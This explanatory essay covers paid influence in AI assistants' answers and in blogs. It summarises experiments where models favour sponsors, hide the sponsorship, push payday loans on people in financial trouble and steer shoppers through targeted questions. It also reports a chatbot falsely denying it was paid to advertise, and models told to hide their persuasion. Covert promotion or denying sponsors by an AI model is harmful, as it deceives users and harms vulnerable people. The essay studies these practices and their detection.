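In the second experiment, the user named the airline they wanted, and the simplest response was to book the ticket. GPT-5.1 instead mentioned a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, an average of 65% left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price.

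Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsor least often of the five models in the table, but when it did mention the sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. How often a model recommends a sponsor therefore seems to be separate from how often it discloses the sponsorship.

These rates of unmentioned sponsorship are less certain than they look, because another language model labelled the answers. In the replication, three models labelled the same 1,000 answers. Two of them marked about a third of the answers as containing an undisclosed sponsorship, while the other marked 5%. An early version of the replication reported a concealment rate of 3%, where the original figure was around 96%. The judging model had read the tested models' hidden reasoning, which repeated the list of sponsors, and had counted this as telling the user.

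Wu and colleagues also tested two services that users might be better off without. In one case, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services when the user needed them. Every model solved the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a study service in 47% of answers, while GPT-5.1 never did.

In the other case, a person was in serious financial trouble and the sponsors offered payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of answers. The nine other models in this test recommended them more than 60% of the time, although the system prompt called for promotion only where it was necessary for the user's benefit. Unlike Colleen Caldwell, who avoided the rehabilitation clinic's offer on PayPerPost, most of the models promoted the lenders.

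The replication reports that models promoted the loans even more often, in 200 of 200 answers from two OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 from ten others. It counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, so a warning against payday loans would also count. The researchers checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that such errors were below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to support that estimate. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the true error rate could be almost 10%. The rates are so high that the models probably do promote the loans often, but the true rate for the two OpenAI models may be below 100%.

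### Steering through questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks the user before recommending anything. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent screen and a poor battery. If the assistant asks only about screens, the user's answers will favour the laptop, and the recommendation can then follow logically from those answers.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this idea with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions targeted to help the sponsor. The targeted questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. Mentioning the platform's commercial interest without targeting the questions changed no final choices.

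Real shoppers might mention battery life without being asked, and the simulated shoppers are little evidence of how often they would. Still, someone who checked only whether the recommendation fitted the shopper's answers could miss this kind of steering.

### What users can do about it

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments using ten models with freely downloadable weights and only two from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to users who seemed rich.

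However, the average depends heavily on the judge. It was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, but 65% and 71% with two other models judging the same answers. When GPT-4o was itself the model being tested, it favoured the sponsor less than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had since updated it.

The researchers also report that their estimate of α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. This may be a coincidence, because the two values may be on different scales. Wu and colleagues' published values for α all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they are probabilities, but in the replication's formula an α of 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

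In the replication's most useful addition, the researchers tested what users can do by adding one of four short requests to the user's message, without changing the system prompt.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
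| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Correction by the operator was less effective. Changing GPT-4o's system prompt to tell it to act only for the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favour the sponsor more in most cases, and nobody has explained why.

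The title attributes the result to the table, but the request that worked best also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which was always the unsponsored one in this experiment. The same rule worked nearly as well without a table on the open models. Travellers can easily use it when they are choosing on price alone, but a similar rule is much harder to write for choosing a therapist or a novel, where the user relies on the assistant's judgement.

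The models were also given both flights. In a real product, the operator could leave the cheaper flight out of the search results, so that even a neutral table would contain only bad options. The researchers expect independent price-comparison services to limit this kind of overcharging. Such services could help with flights, but the researchers acknowledge that they would do little for someone in financial distress who takes the first loan on offer.

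All these experiments measure what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studies what people choose after talking to them.

### Rewriting a finished answer

An operator could instead let the model answer normally and then have a second program work an ad into the text. This would suit a company that sells ads on only some questions, since it wouldn't have to change the main model. The operator could also compare the answers with and without the ad, which outsiders can't do.

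What the rewriting program learns depends on how the company measures success. *LLMAdBench* (2026) has people compare two versions of an answer that contains an ad and judge, among other things, which reads more smoothly, which has the more visible ad, which keeps more useful content and which seems less manipulative. These aims can conflict. An obvious ad interrupts the text, so a company that rewarded only smoothness would probably get ads that readers fail to notice.

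### An auction over the wording

In ChatGPT's ad auction, companies compete for a card below the answer. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed an auction in which they pay to influence the answer itself. The ideal outcome gives each possible answer y to a question x the probability

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

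The first term on the right, π_ref(y | x), is the probability that the ordinary model would give that answer. Each rᵢ(x, y) is the value that advertiser i places on the answer, and the formula adds these values. The operator sets τ, a positive number that controls how strongly advertisers can change the answer. Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

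Suppose an assistant is equally likely to recommend two brands of running shoe. One company values a recommendation of its brand at 1, and nobody pays for the other. Setting τ = 1 multiplies the sponsored brand's weight by e, or about 2.72, and leaves the other's unchanged, so the sponsored brand's probability rises from 50% to 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. At τ = 0.5 the multiplier is e², about 7.39, and the probability rises to 88%. A brand that the model would otherwise name 5% of the time would rise to about 13% at τ = 1 and 28% at τ = 0.5. Payment cannot produce an answer that the ordinary model would never give.

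The formula maximises the advertisers' expected value minus a penalty for departing from the ordinary model's probabilities. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Soumalias and colleagues use closeness to the ordinary model as a convenient stand-in for usefulness to the user. This ignores what a change costs the user, so replacing a $600 flight with a $1,300 one can carry the same penalty as replacing one good hotel with another.

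Nobody can list every possible answer, so their system, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidates and draws one with probabilities based on the formula. An ordinary model seldom names particular brands, so it would produce few candidates that advertisers want. MOSAIC therefore gives the model short descriptions of the advertisers, then adjusts the candidates' probabilities to correct for the effect of those descriptions. As the number of candidates grows, the selection probabilities approach the ideal ones. The operator doesn't need access to the model's weights.

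MOSAIC's payment rule makes it best for each advertiser, on average, to report its true values. An earlier design by Dütting and colleagues had companies bid for the answer piece by piece as the model wrote it. A travel company could pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the bidding for the brand name at the end. MOSAIC avoids this because advertisers assign values to complete answers.

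In one example from the paper, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online. The combined answer recommends MusicMastery for lessons and InstaTune for learning tools, and nothing in it indicates that either company paid. The operator could require a label in every candidate answer. If it didn't, advertisers that expected labels to put readers off would value unlabelled answers more highly, and the auction would tend to select them.

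### Training the preference in

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high ratings from people without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Soumalias and colleagues note that their auction has the same mathematical objective, except that the value advertisers place on an answer replaces the human ratings. A model trained perfectly on the auction's objective would give the same answers as the auction.

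Training is too slow and expensive to repeat for every question and every new set of sponsors. It would better suit a long-term sponsor or a company that wants to promote its own products. Even without a written instruction, the training data and reward records would exist inside the company.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. It intervenes more deeply than prompting but, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. To use it for advertising, the operator would first have to find the internal pattern that represents a product or company. Wu and colleagues mention steering as a possibility but tested only prompts, so their results provide little evidence about how well models would resist steering or training.

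### The discussions at OpenAI

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI employees had discussed ways for its models to prioritize sponsored content in ChatGPT's answers. The following month OpenAI announced its plan for ads and promised that the ads would not influence those answers.

The report describes only a discussion, and the promise may mean that OpenAI considered this idea and rejected it. But the report suggests that OpenAI chose to keep payment out of the answers, and a company can reconsider that choice when it needs revenue. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a polite suggestion in the system prompt was enough to make most models favour a sponsor.

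## Whether people notice paid influence, and whether labels help

Paid influence on AI answers does less harm if readers can tell that someone paid for it. Researchers have studied whether readers notice paid influence for longer in human-written articles than in AI answers, mostly using ads that news sites publish in the format of their own stories. These experiments date from about a decade after PayPerPost opened. Every paid article in them carried a label, but many PayPerPost posts did not, so blog readers in 2006 probably found paid posts harder to recognize.

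### Labels on sponsored articles

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a web page with two stories, one of which was an ad written as news. They made twelve versions of the ad, varying the wording and position of its label. Only 17 readers, or 7%, identified the story as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". The wording evidently mattered, but the factor of seven is rough because it probably compares about 15 people with 2.

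In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. The share of readers who looked at the label was 40% when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle, and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% of readers identified the articles as advertising, so many must have looked at a label without realizing that the article was an ad.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, tested a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most read a Bank of America-sponsored article about mobile banking on a page that looked like Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Overall, 9% recognised it as advertising.

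| Label on the article | Readers who recognised the ad |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor | 12.0% |
| Any wording, in small grey text | 5.5% |
| Any wording, in large text on a red box | 11.0% |

The researchers asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where. They counted only people who pointed to the article or the whole page. Some readers may have understood that the bank paid for the article but taken "advertising" to mean banners, so the true rate could be higher than 9%. The differences between labels are more reliable because everyone answered the same questions.

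Clearer labels therefore help, but even the plainest wording failed with almost nine in ten readers. Publishers also have a reason to avoid plain wording. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers recognised the ads too easily.

### Ads woven into a chatbot's answers

In 2024, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* reported that AI models could shift shoppers' preferences without their noticing. That same year, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, looked more closely at what people notice. (This is a different Tang from the one who mapped the Chinese article network.)

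The researchers built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, matched a product to each conversation's topic and told the model to mention it subtly in the answer. In sessions of about half an hour, including questionnaires, 179 people used the chatbot for short tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. About a third saw no ads, a third saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer.

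The chatbot mentioned products almost eight times per conversation. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot named Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular, which is reasonable because assistants often name popular brands without payment.

In one case, the model inserted an ad for the design tool Canva into a teacher's cover letter. The participant noticed it and complained, but an applicant who missed it would have sent the ad to an employer under their own name.

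In a study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, about half of the participants who were shown a "Sponsored" link noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. The published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, reports two clicks, while the earlier version reports three or four. Roughly 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads, and most of them wanted the ads to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise and it said no, so asking an assistant about its sponsors is evidently not a reliable check.

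Tang, Sun and colleagues found that, among people who used GPT-4o, those who saw unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those who saw no ads did. Some had mistaken the advertisers' links for sources. The chatbot scored lower with labelled ads than with unlabelled ones on every quality they asked about. Each group had only about 30 people, so a larger study could easily produce a different ranking.

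### The places where readers overlook an ad

An ad's position within the answer affects how easily people see it and how much they mind it. *LLMAdBench* separates these effects by keeping the answer fixed and moving a short ad, typically about 25 words, among four places. The benchmark shows where an ad is hardest to see, but not how many ordinary users would miss it, because the people who compared the versions knew they were looking for an ad.

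The benchmark turns the comparisons into a score for each place, and the four scores add up to 1. Leaving ties aside, people judge an ad in place A easier to notice than one in place B with probability

v_A / (v_A + v_B)

where v_A and v_B are the visibility scores of the two places. The same formula applies to the scores for overall preference.

| Place of the ad | Visibility, no label | Preference, no label | Visibility, labelled | Preference, labelled |
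|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.802 | 0.132 | 0.605 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.200 | 0.209 |
| Late in the answer | 0.017 | 0.352 | 0.105 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.136 | 0.281 | 0.091 | 0.364 |

Without labels, an ad before the answer was easier to notice than one late in the answer 98% of the time (0.802 / 0.819). With labels, the figure fell to 85%. Labeled and unlabeled ads were never compared directly, so the scores don't show how much a label increases an ad's visibility overall.

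People liked unlabelled ads most where they were hardest to notice, so a company that adjusted its ads to please users could end up hiding them without anyone deciding to. When the ad had a label, people preferred it after the answer, which is where OpenAI puts its cards in ChatGPT. A label may lead a company to separate its ads from the answer even if few users act on the label.

### Choosing a book with a model's help

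Unlike these studies, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, published in April 2026 by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, measured what people chose. It reports two preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and methods beforehand. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it.

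Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to participants and marked them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed its suggestions in a row that people could swipe through. In one of these groups, the sponsored book came first, but the model described all books neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the model to conceal what it was doing.

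| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone barely changed people's choices. The result for search was statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance, and the extra 4.4 points for placement in a chat could also be chance. Persuasion added another 34.4 points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. PayPerPost's advertisers similarly expected persuasion to work better than placement when they paid bloggers to write about their products instead of buying banners beside the posts.

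The models praised sponsored books lavishly, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote an average of 67 more words about each. They also added caveats about the other books or dismissed them in a flat sentence. Outright falsehoods were rare. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model criticized the alternatives, but this is only a correlation, because the experiment didn't control when the models used each tactic.

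### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. For example, someone who named four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The 17.9% is therefore an average score, not the share of participants who noticed the steering.

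Most people failed because they didn't notice any bias. In the group with open persuasion and no labels, only 22.3% reported any, but the books named by those who did were sponsored 80.1% of the time (0.223 × 0.801 gives the 17.9%).

The score is harder to interpret for the group with labels, because a participant could read every label, consider the promotion fair, report no bias and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people did not connect the labels with the question about bias. The 35.1% is therefore a poor guide to how many people saw the labels.

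Telling the model to conceal its persuasion cut detection accuracy by about half, to 9.5%, but also made the model less persuasive. It personalised its praise less and described the other books more fully. The excess of sponsored choices over the 20% expected by chance also fell by half, from 41.2 to 20.7 points. At least with these models, a sponsor would have had to give up many sales to hide its influence.

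### Why the book labels did so little

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for the number of comparisons) but doesn't rule out an effect. The standard errors for the two groups, 2.4 and 2.5 points, imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. If the true reduction were 12.5 points, labels would have prevented a fifth of the sponsored choices, and almost half of the participants would still have picked a sponsored book.

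The comparison is also slightly less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups from a single pool. The group without labels took part in the January experiment, and the group with labels took part in the February one.

One likely reason the labels had a weak effect is that they marked only part of the influence. On a search page, a sponsor gets a better position, which a label on the book discloses. In a conversation, the model can also discourage people from choosing the other books, which have no label. The models persuaded in much the same way with or without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

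Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers infer that persuaded readers really wanted the books they had chosen, but this is weak evidence, since most people in every group took the dollar over a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 points in the chat group without persuasion, and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

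The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Apparently they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. The explanation also described the study as research on manipulation, which by itself may have put some people off their book.

### Disclosing the instructions

A fuller disclosure worked better than a label alone in an experiment on politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for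 and the order to hide its aim.

At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the AI label gave them no new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2017 study by Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa on sponsored Facebook posts for the similar point that disclosure changes people's reactions mainly when it reveals an intention they didn't know about.

The warning in the book experiment also revealed that the chatbot would promote certain products, so it is unclear why it had a much smaller effect. Seeing the actual instructions may make a stronger impression than a general warning. People may also resist being talked into a policy more than being talked into a novel. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing shoppers a shopping assistant's instructions.

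Warnings had little effect in another experiment, on flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

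The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the effects on trust were statistically significant, but all the effects were small, and the difference between the effects on trust and on belief could be due to chance.

### Labels or limits on persuasion

These results support restricting what an operator may tell a shopping assistant to do, in addition to any legal duty to label. Judging by the book experiment, if a rule let sponsors buy the first place in a row of suggestions but barred the model from arguing for their products, sponsored choices would fall from about 61% to 27%, a far larger change than the labels achieved. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims in this way and having independent auditors inspect system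 prompts.

Labels would still be useful even when shoppers ignore them, because they give journalists and regulators something to count, as they did in the audits of ChatGPT's ads. Labels work better when the ad is a separate item, because the label then covers everything the sponsor bought.

It is uncertain how far the book experiment applies to other purchases. The books came from lists of the decade's best and cost no more than $10 each, so people who followed the model's advice lost little and had little reason to resist it. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which ruled out the most common defence against a biased adviser. Someone choosing a mortgage would have more reason to check the advice, but might find it harder to judge.

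The experiment could also understate what a real sponsor could achieve, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, while an advertiser would target people already likely to be interested.

The typical participant finished in about 11 minutes and used the assistant only once. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn to discount its enthusiasm, or might come to rely on the assistant the way readers relied on a favourite blogger.

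## What hidden payment does to trust

PayPerPost's critics assumed that readers would stop trusting bloggers once they learned about the payments. Jason Calacanis called trust the currency of blogging, and Pete Blackshaw expected paid posts to exhaust readers' trust in all bloggers. The claim combines trust in a blogger caught hiding a payment, trust in blogs in general, and willingness to keep reading, which need not change together.

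Nobody seems to have measured how PayPerPost itself affected trust. Nine years after the marketplace opened, Liljander, Gummerus and Söderlund (2015) wrote in *Young consumers' responses to suspected covert and overt blog marketing* that researchers had "only recently started to investigate" how readers react when they learn that a company sponsored a recommendation. The evidence therefore comes from later experiments with other blogs.

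### A blogger caught hiding the money

The experiment closest to a PayPerPost scandal is *The blog and the bountiful* (2015). Colliander and Erlandsson showed one group of blog readers a tabloid report that a company had secretly sponsored the blogger in exchange for favourable reviews. Another group did not see the report. Readers who saw it liked the blog less and found it less credible, but they thought no worse of the company and were no less willing to buy its product.

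The researchers explain the damage to the blog partly by parasocial interaction, the one-sided sense of friendship a reader can develop with a writer. They explain why the company escaped damage partly by correspondence bias, the tendency to take what people say as their real opinion even when they had an outside reason to say it. A reader who learns that a blogger took money to praise a coat may still assume that she likes it.

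That result probably doesn't hold everywhere, so the big brands that demanded disclosure from PayPerPost may have been right to worry. Liljander and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh in which readers thought less of a brand when they learned about a paid placement after reading the post, but not when they learned about it beforehand. A company like Hewlett-Packard also had to fear news stories about a whole campaign, which could reach far more people than one blog.

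### Suspicion and open sponsorship

Most readers never see a tabloid exposé and may only suspect that someone paid for a post. Liljander and colleagues tested the effect of that suspicion. They gave 128 business students a printed post from a real food blog with a recipe for a Mediterranean-style pie. One version named no brands. Another named a well-known dairy company's cheese, butter and crème fraîche. In the third, which also named the products, the blogger explained that the company had supplied the ingredients and asked her to use them.

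| Version of the post | Believed a company sponsored it | Trustworthiness of the blogger | Interest in the blog | Interest in the recipe and ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brands | 11% | 4.23 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| Brand names only | 77% | 3.91 | 3.14 | 3.66 |
| Brand names and open sponsorship | 100% | 4.10 | 2.47 | 3.06 |

None of the differences in trustworthiness was statistically significant. Open sponsorship reduced interest in the blog, including wanting to read more of it, and interest in the recipe, including wanting to buy the ingredients. Suspicion alone had no detectable effect on either. When the researchers regrouped the students by what they believed, those who suspected a hidden sponsor were about as interested in the blog (3.34) as those who suspected nothing (3.37).

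Students lost interest in the blogger who disclosed a company's support, but not in the one who only looked suspicious. Yet 59% of the same students thought bloggers should disclose such support.

This result has several limits. With only about 40 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. The students had no earlier relationship with the blogger, so they had little trust to lose, and choosing a butter is a low-stakes decision. The researchers also excluded six people who had overlooked the sponsorship statement and so could hardly have objected to it. Among all readers, the statement would probably have done less damage.

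Other experiments also found that disclosure lowers trust, but that the effect depends on the wording. Hwang and Jeong, in *This is a sponsored blog post, but all opinions are my own* (2016), found that a plain statement of sponsorship made a blogger less credible than no statement. The loss disappeared when the blogger added that the opinions were honest, especially among readers who were sceptical of product reviews. In *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers’ Trust and Attitudes*, disclosure lowered trust in reviewers overall, but readers found a review that disclosed a free product as acceptable as one that disclosed nothing.

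A dishonest blogger can promise honesty as easily as an honest one. If sceptical readers find the promise reassuring, they are relying on a sentence that doesn't help them tell the two apart.

Together, these results give bloggers an incentive to hide payments, because disclosure always loses some readers' interest and hiding a payment damages credibility only if somebody finds out. Lynn Terry had already noticed the effect of disclosure when she said she disguised her links because they had a higher conversion rate that way.

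### Whether readers come back

*The Impact of Influencer Motives and Commonness Perceptions on Follower Reactions* (Gerrath and Usrey, 2021) is unusual in having data on what blog visitors did, as opposed to whether they wanted to read more. Two small British family blogs gave the researchers access to visitor statistics for 304 paid reviews, all of which disclosed the payment. Gerrath and Usrey looked at each review's bounce rate, the share of visits that ended without the visitor opening another page.

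Visitors were more likely to leave after a more favourable review. The link was weaker when the blogger gave a personal reason for accepting the deal, such as a long-standing interest in the product. All the reviews were paid for, so the data can't show whether payment itself drove anyone away. A high bounce rate is also an imperfect sign of displeasure, because a parent who searches for a pushchair review may find the answer and leave satisfied.

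An experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that praise is the problem. They asked 199 people to imagine returning to a technology blog and reading a sponsored review of a smart speaker. When the blogger gave only a business reason for the deal, readers' average intention to come back was 5.69 after a negative review, 4.46 after a balanced one and 3.06 after a positive one. When the blogger expressed a personal interest, the scores fell from 5.28 to 4.30. Readers who know about the money evidently take criticism as a sign of independence, since the sponsor would not have wanted it.

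PayPerPost let advertisers insist on praise. Readers in the experiment liked sponsored posts of this kind least, but they knew about the payment. A reader of an undisclosed post had no reason to hold the praise against the blogger.

### Surveys of trust in blogs

If paid posts damaged blogging as a whole, trust in blogs should have fallen after PayPerPost opened in June 2006. But trust was already low before PayPerPost could have affected it. Blogs were the least trusted news medium in a survey of 10,230 adults in ten countries, carried out in March and April 2006 for the BBC, Reuters and the Media Center (Poynter, 2006).

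Ipsos' *The Business Impact Of Blogs* reports interviews with 2,214 internet users in five European countries in September 2006. It found that 24% trusted product reviews on private individuals' blogs, compared with 30% for newspaper reviews and 17% for television advertisements. Trust in blog reviews was 35% in France and 15% in Britain. But fewer than a quarter of those interviewed had ever read or written a blog, so most were judging blogs by reputation, if they knew of them at all.

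In the spring of 2008, Forrester asked Americans about the sources they used. Bernoff (2008), in *Time To Rethink Your Corporate Blogging Ideas*, reports that 18% trusted personal blogs and 16% trusted company blogs, compared with 60% for consumer ratings and reviews.

The surveys don't show that two years of paid posts caused the change from 24% to 18%. They covered different countries and used different scales. Forrester asked about blogs in general and counted only people who used each source, while Ipsos asked about product reviews and counted everyone online.

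Some figures are more favourable. Progressive Grocer's *Nielsen* describes a survey of 25,000 internet users in 50 countries in which 70% trusted consumer opinions posted online. destinationCRM's *Bloggers Trusted More Than Celebrity Endorsements* reports that by 2011 women's trust in the bloggers they read had grown for four years, according to the blog network BlogHer. More than half of American women who read blogs said they had bought something on a blog's recommendation. BlogHer had an interest in that result, and it asked women about bloggers they had already chosen to read.

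Readership is easier to track than trust. According to Bernoff, the share of people who read blogs at least once a month rose from 25% in 2007 to 37% in 2008, when the argument over PayPerPost was loudest. Blogging might have grown even faster without paid posts, but readers did not leave in large numbers. People also read blogs without trusting them much, so trust could have fallen without reducing readership.

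### How hidden payment weakens honest praise

Blackshaw's argument holds even if readers aren't angry, because hidden payment makes praise less informative. A sensible reader should therefore give all praise less weight, including honest praise. An example with invented numbers shows how much less.

Suppose half of all products are good. Honest bloggers aren't perfect judges, so they praise 80% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones. If every blogger is honest, the chance that a praised product is good is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.

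Now suppose that sponsors secretly pay a share s of the bloggers, who then praise everything. Readers can't tell them from the others. The probability that a praised product is good becomes

P(good | praise) = [0.8(1 − s) + s] / {[0.8(1 − s) + s] + [0.2(1 − s) + s]} = (0.8 + 0.2s) / (1 + s)

If 30% of bloggers are paid, the chance that a praised product is good is 0.86 / 1.3, or 66%. If 60% are paid, it is 0.92 / 1.6, or about 58%, which is not much better than a coin toss. The honest bloggers judge products as well as before, but readers learn less from their praise because they can't distinguish it from paid praise.

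Because paid bloggers never criticise in this example, a product that gets a bad review is still 80% likely to be bad, but there are fewer bad reviews to find. Bloggers criticise a bad product in 80% of posts about it when all of them are honest, 56% when 30% take money, and 32% when 60% do.

Labels would undo the damage if readers noticed them. They could then ignore the paid posts, and praise in the rest would again mean 80%. Honest bloggers would therefore gain as much from other people's disclosure as readers would.

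The calculation assumes that readers know how common paid praise is. If they believe that every blogger is honest when 30% are not, they will keep treating praise as 80% reliable when it is only 66% reliable. Their trust will not fall, and they will buy more bad products. A company that reports steady trust among its users may therefore have behaved well or hidden its influence successfully.

### Mayzlin's model of disguised promotion

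*Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) showed that people may be right to keep listening to ordinary conversation online even if companies can pass off advertising as part of it. The paper opens with an example from 1999, when the promotion firm Electric Artists sent employees to Britney Spears fans' message boards to recommend a new singer, Christina Aguilera. The employees wrote like fans, and Aguilera's first album entered the charts at number one.

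In the model, two companies sell competing products at the same price, and one product is better. The companies and some early customers know which one, and those customers post honest messages in its favour. Each company can add disguised messages praising its own product. A shopper who doesn't know which product is better reads one message at random and decides what to buy. She knows that companies post in disguise, but not who wrote the message she reads.

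If N_U is the number of honest messages, and the companies with the better and worse products post N_b and N_w messages, the chance that the shopper reads a message in favour of the better product is

(N_U + N_b) / (N_U + N_b + N_w)

A company that posts N messages pays aN + N²/2, so each additional message costs more than the last. It chooses N to maximise its expected revenue (the price P times its chance of a sale) minus this cost.

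With a = 0, one unit of honest messages (say, a hundred posts) and a price of 6 in the model's units, the two companies' best choices are 0.8 units of disguised promotion for the better product and 1.2 for the worse one. Counting honest messages, the better product still gets more praise, 1.8 units against 1.2. A shopper who follows the message she reads will choose correctly 60% of the time. That is better than guessing, so she should follow it.

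The company with the worse product promotes more because nobody else will praise it, while honest customers already do some of the better company's advertising for free. Economists' usual models of advertising predict the opposite, since a good product brings repeat customers, whose purchases repay the cost of an advertisement. The difference matters to readers. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, another theoretical analysis, concludes that manipulation makes forums more informative if better companies do more of it, and less informative if worse companies do.

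Mayzlin's result holds only if some messages are honest and disguised ones are costly. Without honest messages, praise doesn't persuade in any equilibrium. When a sale is worth more, companies post more disguised messages, and messages become less reliable. In the example, raising the price from 6 to 12 lowers the shopper's chance of choosing correctly from 60% to about 57%. Mayzlin suggests that regulation matters most where honest messages are few and the price is high, and gives forums about cancer treatments as a possible case. The blog posts about brain tumour radiation that Matt Cutts collected in 2007 would fit this description.

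In this example, halving the cost of posting has the same effect as doubling the price. Language models make promotional articles much cheaper to write, so by this reasoning they should make praise on the open web less reliable even if no company becomes greedier. The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped also promoted many small brands that may have had few honest reviews.

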